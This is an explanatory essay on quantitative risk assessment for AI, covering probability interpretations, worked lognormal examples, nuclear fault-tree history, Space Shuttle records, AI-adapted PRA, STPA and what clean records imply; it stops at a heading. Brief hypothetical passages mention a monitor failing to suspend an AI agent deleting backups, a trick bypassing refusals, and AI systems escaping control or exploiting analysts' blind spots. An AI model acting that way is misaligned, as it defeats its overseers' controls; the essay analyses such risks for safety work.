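# Quantitative risk assessment for AI: assigning probabilities to risk factors, and the limits of quantifying catastrophe

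## What it means to put a probability on an AI risk

Quantitative risk assessment breaks a possible harm into parts, puts numbers on each part, and combines the numbers to estimate how much harm to expect and how likely the worst outcomes are. Nuclear engineers, aircraft designers and insurers have used versions of it for decades. Its application to AI is recent and mainly concerns general-purpose models, which might help an attacker break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, or might escape their developers' control. The result is a statement such as "a 10% probability of more than $1 billion in damage next year".

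AI developers have mostly measured what their models can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that leading companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for these capabilities, which don't measure the risk itself. The definition of risk that this work borrows from engineering helps show the difference.

### From hazard to risk

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a risk analysis as an answer to three questions about what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. Each thing that can happen is a scenario, *s*, with a probability, *p*, and a consequence, *x*. The risk is the whole list of triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*).

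A hazard is a source of possible harm and, unlike a risk, has no likelihood attached. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard for any vessel, though crossing it is very risky in a rowboat and not on the *Queen Elizabeth*. They say safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

An AI model that can write working attack code is a hazard in this sense. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) insist in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability test score is an input to a risk calculation, not its output. A risk scenario connects the two by describing a sequence of events that leads from the hazard to a specific harm. For example, a criminal group might get hold of the model, use it to enter a hospital's network, encrypt the patient records and demand a ransom. The calculation then uses risk factors, which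 are the separate quantities in the scenario. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues use four: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They keep actors and attempts separate because AI might lead more people to attack and might also help existing attackers work faster.

Engineers often multiply probability by consequence and call the product the risk. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a university textbook page, gives the result in euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick think the product is misleading. A certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion have the same product, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of that much or more.

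Kaplan and Garrick's definition requires a list of every scenario, which nobody can produce. Critics of an early reactor safety study objected that the scenarios that worried them were the ones the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick reply by adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability like the rest, based on the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. This is better than ignoring unlisted scenarios, but a few years of experience with fast-changing AI models provides little evidence for estimating that probability. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a model like theirs would normally include a term for unlisted routes to success, but they set it to zero for simplicity.

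### Two meanings of "probability"

Each triplet contains a probability, and people have argued for two centuries about what a probability is.

On one view, a probability is a long-run frequency, such as the share of heads in a great many tosses. This works well for events that repeat but badly for a single case, because any case belongs to many classes with different frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of its author's probability of living to 80, which has one value for him as a male, another as a non-smoker, and possibly a third as a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname. Richard von Mises, a mathematician who held the frequency view, accepted that "probability of death" has no meaning for one person. By that standard, the probability that a particular AI model causes a catastrophe has no meaning either.

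On the other view, a probability is a degree of belief. A standard way to define it is through betting. Your probability for an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If your prices are inconsistent, someone can trade with you in a way that guarantees you a loss. Suppose you price bets on two mutually exclusive events at 0.10 each, but price a bet on one or the other happening at 0.15. Someone can buy the combined bet from you for 0.15, sell you the two separate ones for 0.20, and keep 0.05 whatever happens. Prices that rule out such a sure loss are called coherent, and they obey the ordinary rules of probability.

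Betting is an awkward way to measure the probability of a catastrophe, because the winner may not be able to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Kaplan and Garrick offer a scale that needs no payout. They define a probability of 0.632 as the confidence you feel that a blind draw from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 will give 632 or lower. You can compare your confidence in any other event with this, including an event that can happen only once.

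They go on to claim that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probability. This is much harder to accept. Coherence only requires that a person's numbers agree with each other. Somebody who gives an AI catastrophe 1% and somebody who gives it 60% can both be perfectly coherent, and philosophers who tried to derive a unique starting point from logic alone, Rudolf Carnap above all, ended up with choices that looked arbitrary. What one can ask of a forecaster is calibration, meaning that events given 10% happen about one time in ten. That test takes many forecasts with known outcomes. (Some writers hold that certain uncertainties admit no probability at all.)

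The two meanings can be combined. A person who has not examined a coin can spread degrees of belief over the possible frequencies of heads in 10,000 tosses. Kaplan and Garrick use this idea in their fuller definition of risk. They give each scenario an uncertain frequency, so the single risk curve becomes a family of curves, one for each level of confidence.

### Chance and ignorance

The same split underlies engineers' distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation, which more knowledge does not remove, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with evidence. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind on a building. The gusts are random, but the statistics that describe them also carry epistemic uncertainty because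 they come from limited records, and longer records improve them.

A numerical example from structural engineering shows how uncertain inputs affect a probability. A structure's strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and its load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, both normally distributed. The structure fails when load exceeds strength, which has a probability of about 0.0027. That result depends on all four inputs being right. If the average strength is really 45, the failure probability is about 0.010, nearly four times as high. An engineer who is unsure of the inputs therefore has a range of failure probabilities.

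Analysts have some choice in whether to treat an uncertainty as aleatory (due to chance) or epistemic (due to lack of knowledge). *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory if not. For example, an analyst who has only industry averages would treat whether a given employee opens a malicious email as aleatory, while an employer who can test the staff would treat it as epistemic. For advanced AI, Touzet and colleagues judge the uncertainty to be largely epistemic. Historical data are scarce, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and developers train the systems on data instead of designing their inner workings part by part.

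### Why a factor gets a distribution

An expert who thinks an attack succeeds between 0.2% and 20% of the time, but records only 2%, leaves out most of what she knows. Recording a probability distribution preserves her uncertainty about the rate. The type of distribution should depend on what kind of quantity the risk factor is.

A beta distribution suits probabilities because it covers only values between 0 and 1 and can be heavily skewed in either direction. PERT is a related distribution for quantities such as counts or dollars. It is defined by a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*, and its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. If the minimum, most likely and maximum numbers of attackers are 2, 10 and 50, the mean is about 15. PERT rules out any value above the maximum, so it is dangerous to use when the maximum is a guess rather than a real limit. A lognormal distribution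 has no upper limit. It describes a positive quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed, and it suits factors that people know only to within a multiple ("ten, give or take a factor of five"). Murray and colleagues fit betas to their probabilities and PERT distributions to their quantities, and mention the lognormal as an alternative they did not use.

### A worked example

Lognormals have one great advantage for explanation: independent ones multiply by a simple formula. Take an invented case.

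Successful attacks per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success

An analyst can give each factor a lognormal distribution and a 90% interval, a range that should hold the true value with 90% probability. The median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, so a range of 2 to 50 actors has a median of 10. The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the factor's logarithm and equals ln(upper end / lower end) / 3.29.

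| | 90% interval | Median | Mean | σ | Share of variance (in logs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 2 to 50 | 10 | 16 | 0.98 | 31% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 1 to 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.42 | 6% |
| Chance of success | 0.002 to 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.053 | 1.40 | 63% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.02 to 7 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.76 | 100% |

The medians multiply to 0.4 attacks a year, or two every five years, while the mean is 1.9. Both figures are correct. They differ almost fivefold because a lognormal distribution is symmetric in ratios, not amounts. A result ten times the median (4) is as likely as a result a tenth of it (0.04), and those two average about 2. In general, the mean of a lognormal is the median times exp(σ²/2), which here is a factor of 4.7. The highest 5% of possible values contribute more than half of the mean, so the "expected" number of attacks mostly reflects the upper tail,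 which an analyst leaves out by multiplying best guesses.

The interval for the result is narrower than the range from 0.004 (the product of the three low ends) to 40 (the product of the three high ends), because the three factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

Why does the chance of success account for 63% of the variance? Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent terms in a sum simply add. They are 0.96, 0.18 and 1.96, for a total of 3.09, and 1.96 is 63% of that. The share depends on the width of the interval in ratio terms and has nothing to do with how important the factor sounds: the chance of success spans a factor of 100, the attempts a factor of 4. This tells a researcher where to spend effort. Fixing the attempts at exactly 2 would leave the result almost as uncertain as before. A study that narrowed the chance of success to between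 0.01 and 0.04 would shrink the final interval to roughly 0.06 to 2.6. It would also cut the mean from 1.9 to about 0.8 with the median unchanged, since much of the original mean came from the possibility that success is common. (Had the study landed on a high value instead, the mean would have gone up.)

The lognormal is still the wrong shape for a chance of success because it has no upper limit, while a probability can't exceed 1. About one draw in 400 from the distribution above exceeds 1. That error is small, but with an interval of 0.05 to 0.9 it would affect about one draw in 25. A beta distribution removes the problem but changes the results. A beta with the same 90% interval, 0.002 to 0.2, has a median of about 0.043, more than twice the lognormal's, and it raises the mean number of attacks from 1.9 to about 2.3. This increase comes from the analyst's choice of curve, since the expert's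 interval is the same in both cases.

All of these figures describe the yearly rate of successful attacks, but the number in a given year also depends on chance. If successful attacks occur independently at a steady rate of 0.4 a year, about two years in three will have none. Averaging over the whole range of possible rates gives a probability of about 42% for at least one successful attack next year. This is a legitimate answer to whether an attack will succeed next year, but it doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from not knowing the rate.

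### When no formula exists

The simple formula no longer applies if a beta distribution replaces one of the lognormals, or if the model adds a step that only some attackers need. Analysts then use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws one random value for each factor from its distribution, say 14 actors, 1.7 attempts and a 5% chance of success, multiplies them to get 1.19, and stores the result. The next draw might give 6, 2.5 and 0.4%, for a result of 0.06. After 100,000 rounds, the computer sorts the results from lowest to highest. The 5,000th and 95,000th mark the ends of the 90% interval, the middle one is the median, and the average estimates the mean. For the example above, the average would typically be off by about 0.03, or by about 0.3 with only 1,000 rounds, because it depends so much on a few rare high draws.

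Monte Carlo simulation is good at carrying all the uncertainty in the inputs through to the output. Running more rounds reduces the simulation error but adds no knowledge about attackers, so Touzet and colleagues somewhat overstate its value when they list it among the methods for coping with scarce data.

The spread in a risk estimate depends on which kinds of uncertainty the model includes. Murray and colleagues arrange their factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, and run one loop of random draws through it. Their experts give ranges for average values, so the spread in the output reflects only epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance of the true averages. The researchers concede that this probably understates the total risk where damage is heavy-tailed, with rare extreme events accounting for much of the total, and they recommend separate models for such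 cases. A fuller method uses two loops, an outer one for ignorance and an inner one for chance.

### What independence assumes

The worked example also assumed that the three factors are independent, which is doubtful. If attacks usually succeed, more people will try them, a link that Murray and colleagues note is missing from their own model. Suppose every individual estimate is unchanged and the logarithms of the number of actors and the chance of success have a correlation of 0.5. The median stays at 0.4, but the mean doubles to 3.7 and the upper end of the interval rises from 7 to about 13.

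Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps can greatly underestimate its chance of success if attackers who pass one step are more likely to pass the next. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all attackers can pass each one. Multiplying gives about a 3% chance of passing all five. But if the same skilled half pass every step and the rest fail at the first, the true chance is 50%. To correct for this, Murray and colleagues ask for each step's probability given that the earlier steps succeeded.

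Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. Touzet and colleagues describe an AI system that detects phishing and a naive risk model that treats each attack on it as an independent, identical trial. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the model underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. Such mistakes are model errors, meaning that the structure of the calculation is wrong, and widening the input intervals may not account for them.

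The arithmetic is the easier part. It combines three intervals into a fourth, and it works equally well on made-up intervals like these. Anyone assessing a real AI system has to justify each interval with evidence, especially the one for the chance of success.

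## How well fault-tree estimates matched real accidents, and how the method was adapted to AI

In the early 1970s, nuclear engineers wanted to estimate the probability of an accident that no commercial reactor had yet suffered. They broke the accident into failures common enough to count, such as pumps that don't start and valves that stick, and used the rates of those failures to calculate the probability of the accident. This practice of tracing accident sequences and giving each step a probability is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Reactors have since run long enough to compare some of the estimates with real accidents, and the Space Shuttle offers a second, rougher comparison.

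### Fault trees and event trees

To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with an unwanted event, identifies what could directly cause it, and does the same for each cause until reaching failures with known rates. Two kinds of logic gate connect events to their causes. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen to produce the one above, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

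An event tree runs forward from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and another where it fails. Fault trees supply the probabilities for the splits.

A hypothetical reactor's emergency cooling has two pumps and a control signal that starts them. Either pump is enough, so the cooling fails if both pumps fail or the signal fails. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the signal 1 time in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities, which gives 1 in 10,000. The OR gate adds the signal's 1 in 10,000 (adding is accurate enough when probabilities are this small), so the cooling fails 2 times in 10,000.

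The event tree then combines this with the rest of the accident. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the core melts once in 5 million years. If the containment building fails in one melt out of ten, radioactivity escapes once in 50 million years. That rate is too low to observe directly, but a test crew can measure inputs to the calculation, such as how often a pump fails to start.

The multiplication is only valid if the pumps fail independently. Suppose 1 in 10 pump failures has a cause that stops both, such as a flood or a mechanic who fits the same wrong seal in both. Each pump still fails 1 time in 100, so tests of single pumps give the same result as before.

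| | Pumps independent | 1 in 10 pump failures stops both |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail | 1.0 in 10,000 | 10.8 in 10,000 |
| Emergency cooling fails | 2.0 in 10,000 | 11.8 in 10,000 |
| Core melts | once in 5 million years | once in 850,000 years |
| Radioactivity escapes | once in 50 million years | once in 8.5 million years |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it limits how much spare equipment helps. If the pumps failed independently, adding a third would halve the cooling system's failure rate, from 2.0 to 1.0 in 10,000. If the shared cause can stop all three, adding the third only lowers the rate from 11.8 to 11.0 in 10,000.

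### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

Before anyone drew fault trees for a whole reactor, estimates of accident probability were based on expert opinion. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 estimate for a severe accident in which the cooling, its emergency backup and the containment all failed. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that no one would ever know the exact figure.

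The first full-scale use of the trees was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years. They analyzed two plants in detail and cut some 130,000 conceivable accident sequences down to 78 that mattered. They ruled out many sequences through basic engineering. For example, pumps can't run without electric power, so a branch where power has failed needs no further branches for pumps. They estimated that a core melt would happen about once in 20,000 years per reactor, or a 1-in-200 chance each year of a melt at one of the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980. They considered the probability accurate to within a factor of 5 either way.

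Rasmussen's team knew that earlier uses of the method had often produced failure rates so small that they contradicted common experience. The team therefore spent a lot of effort on common-cause failures. It was reassured to find that 51 of the 78 sequences needed no more than one safety system to fail, so those sequences did not depend on two systems failing together.

There was too little operating experience to confirm the estimate. With no core melt in about 300 reactor-years, the data alone could rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 100 per reactor-year (at 95% confidence), and the estimate was 200 times lower than that.

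After a congressman complained about the study's summary, the NRC appointed seven outside reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), endorsed the use of fault trees. The reviewers could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds, a factor of 5, were much too narrow. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the handling of common-cause failures, but did not propose replacement bounds.

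Their worst example concerns three neighboring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they drop into place. Suppose one rod fails 1 time in 10,000, which is consistent with the results the reviewers quote. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion times. If the other two rods also fail in 1% of single failures, the probability is one in a million. Rasmussen's team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, one in a billion. The ordinary average is about one in two million, 500 times higher. No measurement favored either way of averaging, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

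They also cited a better kind of evidence, a test in which operators of an American-designed reactor in Germany found that its rapid shutdown system didn't work. There had been one such failure in 659 reactor-years. Because the system was tested monthly, a failure would go undetected for about two weeks on average. These figures imply that the system would fail about 6 times in 100,000 when needed, which is four to five times the study's estimate. A single incident is weak evidence, but it reflects the whole system, including failures with shared causes.

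Some of the errors made reactors look too dangerous. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled safety equipment and the operators improvised, but the study made almost no allowance for that kind of adaptability. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* examines the panel's conclusions alongside those of EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, and concludes that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. The company had helped quantify the original trees, which gave it a reason to find them pessimistic but not to criticize the error bars.

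Bounds that are too narrow also make the mean too low, as with the lognormal attack rates in the previous section. For a median of 1 in 20,000, the mean is about 1 in 12,000 if the 90% interval extends a factor of 5 either way, and about 1 in 2,400 if it extends a factor of 30. Lewis and colleagues wrote that some readers had mistaken the study's medians for means and so thought it predicted fewer failures than it did.

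The NRC accepted the criticism in a policy statement of January 1979. It no longer regarded the estimate of overall reactor risk as reliable, but it still supported wider use of the method. A commission lawyer named Lewis, not the review's chairman of the same name, later sent the statement to a licensing appeal board (Lewis, 1979).

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Ten weeks after that statement, on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

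The accident at Three Mile Island supported the fault-tree analysis. It involved an unplanned shutdown, a small coolant leak and human error, all of which Rasmussen's team had identified as important contributors to risk when the classic feared accident was the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators were giving these causes enough attention. The damage outside the plant was also small, as the 1975 study had predicted for most core melts.

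The accident is less informative about the total core-melt frequency. At the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the probability of a core melt within the first 500 reactor-years is about 2.5%. At the upper end of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, it is 12%. American power reactors have now passed 4,000 reactor-years with one core melt, compared with the 0.2 expected at the central estimate. A single event is not enough to distinguish a good estimate from one that is several times too low.

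The worldwide record looks worse. By March 2011 commercial reactors had run for more than 14,000 reactor-years, in which about 0.7 core melts would be expected at the 1975 rate. The three accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five cores. That is about one core for every 2,800 reactor-years, or one accident for every 4,700. The comparison is unfair to Rasmussen's team, who studied two American designs and did not claim that their estimate applied to Soviet reactors. But it shows how far a fleet's record can differ from an estimate based on two of its reactors. Lewis and colleagues had already objected that the team extended its results to 98 other reactors without widening the error bounds.

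The choice between counting cores and counting accidents arises from Fukushima, where three reactor cores melted from a single cause. An earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators at neighboring reactors, even though these were nominally separate pieces of equipment with separate failure rates.

In an addendum on common-cause failures, the NRC argued that "what if" questions outside the event tree's sequences were not meaningful and needed no further thought. A footnote limited this claim to failures that begin inside the plant. The team estimated external causes separately and judged that earthquakes and floods added little risk. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced about earthquakes, and also about fires. The team's ranking of internal causes held up well at Three Mile Island, but its judgment that external causes added little looks much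 weaker after Fukushima.

In a later study of five plants, the NRC advised caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year because of remaining uncertainties in the method. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety practices, goes further in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, arguing that the results are too optimistic because plant owners assume that designs have no flaws, that aging does no damage, that pressure vessels never fail and that workers make fewer mistakes than they really do. These assumptions all lower the estimated risk, but the report leaves out errors that raise it, such as ignoring what operators can do to rescue a failing plant.

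### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle program alone had enough flights to test a failure estimate. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, and wrote an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among NASA management. He remarked that management's figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years with only one expected loss.

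NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The chance of two or more losses was about 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was right.

The managers had not derived their number from a fault tree, so its inaccuracy doesn't count against the method. A much cruder approach in Feynman's appendix did better. A range safety officer had counted the failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a mature rocket built with special care might get its failure rate slightly below 1 in 100. The Shuttle's failure rate was 1 in 68.

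Near the end of the program, NASA analysts used their risk model to recalculate the risk of the early flights, including weaknesses that engineers had since discovered or fixed. They estimated the chance of a loss at roughly 1 in 10 for each of the first flights and about 1 in 90 for the last. The early figure relies on hindsight and may be too high. At 1 in 10, the first 25 flights should have produced two or three losses. There was one, though so few losses would happen about a quarter of the time. Even so, the people who approved the early flights were unaware of most of the risk.

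Before the *Challenger* accident, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and before the *Columbia* accident they had seen foam break off the fuel tank and strike the orbiter. Managers gave these problems far too low a probability of causing an accident because earlier flights had survived them.

For both technologies, building the fault tree was more useful than the total probability it produced. Rasmussen's team discovered that a check valve was the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one reactor type, and the plants concerned dealt with it. The valve would still have ranked first if every probability had been wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction. The total depends on each of those probabilities, on the shared causes and on whatever the analysts left out. It is least reliable when it is very small, because omitting a cause with a probability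 of 1 in 10,000 hardly changes a total of 1 in 100 but makes a total of one in a million about 100 times too low. The NRC now uses PRA alongside engineering judgment throughout its regulation.

### From reactor parts to AI systems

A fault tree requires a system that can be divided into parts. In a power grid, for example, engineers can measure and combine the failure rates of generators, lines and breakers. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that neural networks don't divide up this way, despite the efforts of researchers who study their internal workings. Developers also keep changing AI systems through further training and new releases, and a system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their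 framework still traces accidents step by step, but without precise probabilities.

The assessor first searches for hazards using a list of aspects of an AI system, in four groups: its capabilities, its domain knowledge (of virology, say), its affordances (the tools and access that let it act), and the impact domains where harm could occur. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the assessor asks whether each aspect is a bottleneck, how it combines with others, and what harm could come from competence as well as incompetence. For example, a system that is good at chemistry might help a poisoner, while one that is bad at it might give a factory worker dangerous advice. The list is meant to keep assessors from considering only scenarios that are already widely discussed.

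The assessor then traces the pathways from these aspects to harm. This means working forward from each aspect, through the system's interactions with other software, its surroundings and society, and also backward from the harm. In the hospital attack from the previous section, working forward from a model's ability to write attack code leads to the criminals and their ransom demand. Working backward from "doctors cannot open patient records" leads to the criminals too, but also to an AI coding agent that installs a faulty update on the same server. A search that began with attackers would miss this second scenario because it involves no attacker.

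The assessor then assigns each scenario a severity level and a likelihood band. The bands are coarse, typically spanning a factor of ten, and reference scales with examples help assessors apply them consistently. In an invented example, an assessor might judge that a scenario has a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 and would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is then between 0.1 and 10 a year, a hundredfold range, because the two tenfold ranges multiply. The assessor also records the evidence and assumptions behind each judgment, which addresses another of the Lewis panel's complaints, that nobody could follow the calculations in the 1975 study.

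Giving a probability as a band may still overstate how precisely it is known. A band one order of magnitude wide extends only a factor of about 3 on either side of its middle. Rasmussen's team had counts of pump and valve failures to work from and used a factor of 5, which its reviewers thought was too narrow. An assessor with much less data on an AI system should probably spread many of the judgments over several bands.

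In the last step, a workbook combines the estimates into a report card that gives overall risk levels and the reasons for them. Decision-makers are meant to weigh the card together with other evidence and their own criteria for acceptable risk. Combining the estimates matters because small risks add up. Twenty separate harms, each with a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, should together produce an average of one event every 50 to 500 years. Connections between the harms don't affect that average, but they can make several harms in the same year more likely. Like the flood that stops both pumps, a trick that gets past the AI model's refusals could open up many of the twenty scenarios at once, because they all run through the same model.

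Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check the bands against. The reactor experience suggests using a report card mainly to rank pathways and find weak points. Wide bands don't much hinder this, as long as the highest- and lowest-ranked pathways are several bands apart.

### Hazard analysis without probabilities

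Some safety engineers think probabilities are a distraction. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, assigns none. It is based on the premise that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. A standard example is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The likely cause is that sensors registered the jolt of the legs unfolding during the descent, the software interpreted this as a touchdown, and the engines shut off above the surface. The sensors, software and engines all did what their specifications required, so a fault tree that included only broken parts would omit this accident.

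An STPA analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. For every control action, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous not to take it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why a controller might do any of these things, such as a wrong belief about the state of the system.

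A monitor that can suspend an AI agent working on a company's servers could fail in several ways. It might not suspend the agent while the agent is deleting backups, or it might react after the damage is done. It might also lift a suspension before anyone has looked at the logs, or suspend the agent halfway through a security update and leave a server exposed. Only the first two are failures to catch the agent in time, and in the last one the suspension itself causes the harm.

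The result is a list of design requirements. It doesn't show whether the half-finished update is a thousand times more likely than the deleted backups, so a company that can afford to fix only one has to judge the likelihoods some other way. An analyst can therefore combine STPA and PRA more easily than the arguments between their supporters suggest, by finding scenarios with STPA and then assigning them likelihood bands. But STPA depends on an accurate diagram, and the analysis will omit any controller or information channel that isn't in it.

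### Must an analyst know the failures in advance?

Jackson and colleagues object that classical PRA assumes analysts can broadly identify how a system might fail before it does. They think this assumption works for reactors and aircraft but fits AI systems badly, because AI systems operate in open-ended environments and their decision-making is opaque.

Reactor analysts could not list every possible accident either. Lewis and colleagues thought a complete fault tree was impossible in principle, and asked only for reasonable assurance that the omissions were small. In its study of five plants, the NRC listed problems that engineers had not properly recognized in 1975, including leaking seals on coolant pumps and hidden dependencies between systems. Rasmussen's team could still reason about accidents they had not listed, because the radioactive material sits in known places, a large release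 requires the fuel to melt, and physicists understand how fuel melts. A containment building therefore offers some protection even against a sequence nobody has thought of.

AI systems have no single step like this for all harms, but certain harms come close. Someone who uses a model to design a pathogen still has to make it in a laboratory, and a gang that extorts money still has to collect it. Tracing backward from these harms can lead to a narrow point where safeguards work against unlisted causes as well as listed ones. It is much harder to name such a point for an AI system that escapes its developers' control. (The broader claim that nobody can enumerate the outcomes of advanced AI is a separate dispute.)

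The objection is stronger when an intelligent opponent can search for causes that the analyst left out of the tree. Saboteurs do this, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect that advanced AI systems could too. Such an opponent is most likely to use the missing causes, and a long period without accidents is weaker evidence that they are rare. The NRC's 1975 study could not fully cover sabotage because Rasmussen's team found no convincing way to estimate how often people would attempt it. Deliberate misuse of AI raises the same difficulty, and the reactor and Shuttle records provide no test of a solution.

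## What past events can say about rare catastrophes

The most direct way to estimate how often something goes wrong is to count how often it already has. Feynman's range safety officer used past launches to put the rocket failure rate at about 1 in 24. Human extinction has never happened, so it has no frequency to extrapolate, as Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. Analysts can count related events instead. Rowe and Beard describe how Martin Hellman used past nuclear near misses to estimate how often a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis occurs. Turning that rate into a probability of extinction requires further judgments that can't be made by counting past events.

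### Choosing what to count

Statisticians call the group of cases in which they count a reference class, and choosing the class can matter more than the counting.

Suppose a company wants to know how often a new AI coding agent will wipe a live database. The company's older agents did so twice in 200,000 sessions, or 1 in 100,000. Other companies that already use the new agent report three wipes in 6,000 sessions, or 1 in 2,000. At 1,000 sessions a day, the company should expect a wipe every 100 days by the first rate and every two days by the second. Either record is a defensible reference class. The first reflects the company's own backups and permissions but involves a different model, while the second involves the right model under different safeguards. The company will have no data on the new agent under its own safeguards until it starts using it.

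For an AI catastrophe, every closely matching class is empty.

### What a clean record rules out

An absence of events still carries some information. If a catastrophe has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Values of *p* that make this less than 5% fit the record badly, so the usual upper bound comes from setting

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

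Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 300 reactor-years without a core melt, 3/*n* is 1 in 100, so that record could rule out only higher rates.

No AI system has caused a disaster with a million deaths. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and four years without such a disaster are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a yearly probability of up to 53% (calculated with the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials). Starting the count in 1956, when AI research got its name, gives 70 years and a bound of about 4%. But the longer record mostly covers programs that could not have caused such a disaster, so it is weak evidence about the risk from more capable systems.

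A developer could count conversations instead. A billion conversations without a catastrophe limit the probability to 3 in a billion per conversation. That limit still allows a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next billion conversations, so a clean record can't by itself rule out a catastrophe over an equally long future period.

A clean record rules out even less if the danger is growing. Suppose the expected number of catastrophes doubles every year. Next year's figure is then about as large as all the previous years' figures combined, just as 16 is one more than 1 + 2 + 4 + 8. The clean record limits the past total to about 3, so it also limits next year's figure to about 3, which again allows a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe. Another ten years without a catastrophe would not improve this bound, because the following year's figure would still be about as large as the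 total before it. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) make a similar point about pandemics in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. Global travel has increased so much that the gaps between past pandemics are a poor guide to the next one.

Long gaps between catastrophes are also common when the underlying risk has not changed. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, consider the claim that sixty years without a war killing more than 5 million people show that the world has become more peaceful. In their data, such wars began 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random, a gap of sixty years or more has a probability of about 52%. Scaling past deaths up to today's population shortens the average gap to 35 years and lowers that probability to 18%, so the sixty-year gap is still weak evidence of a change.

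### When a few events make up most of the total

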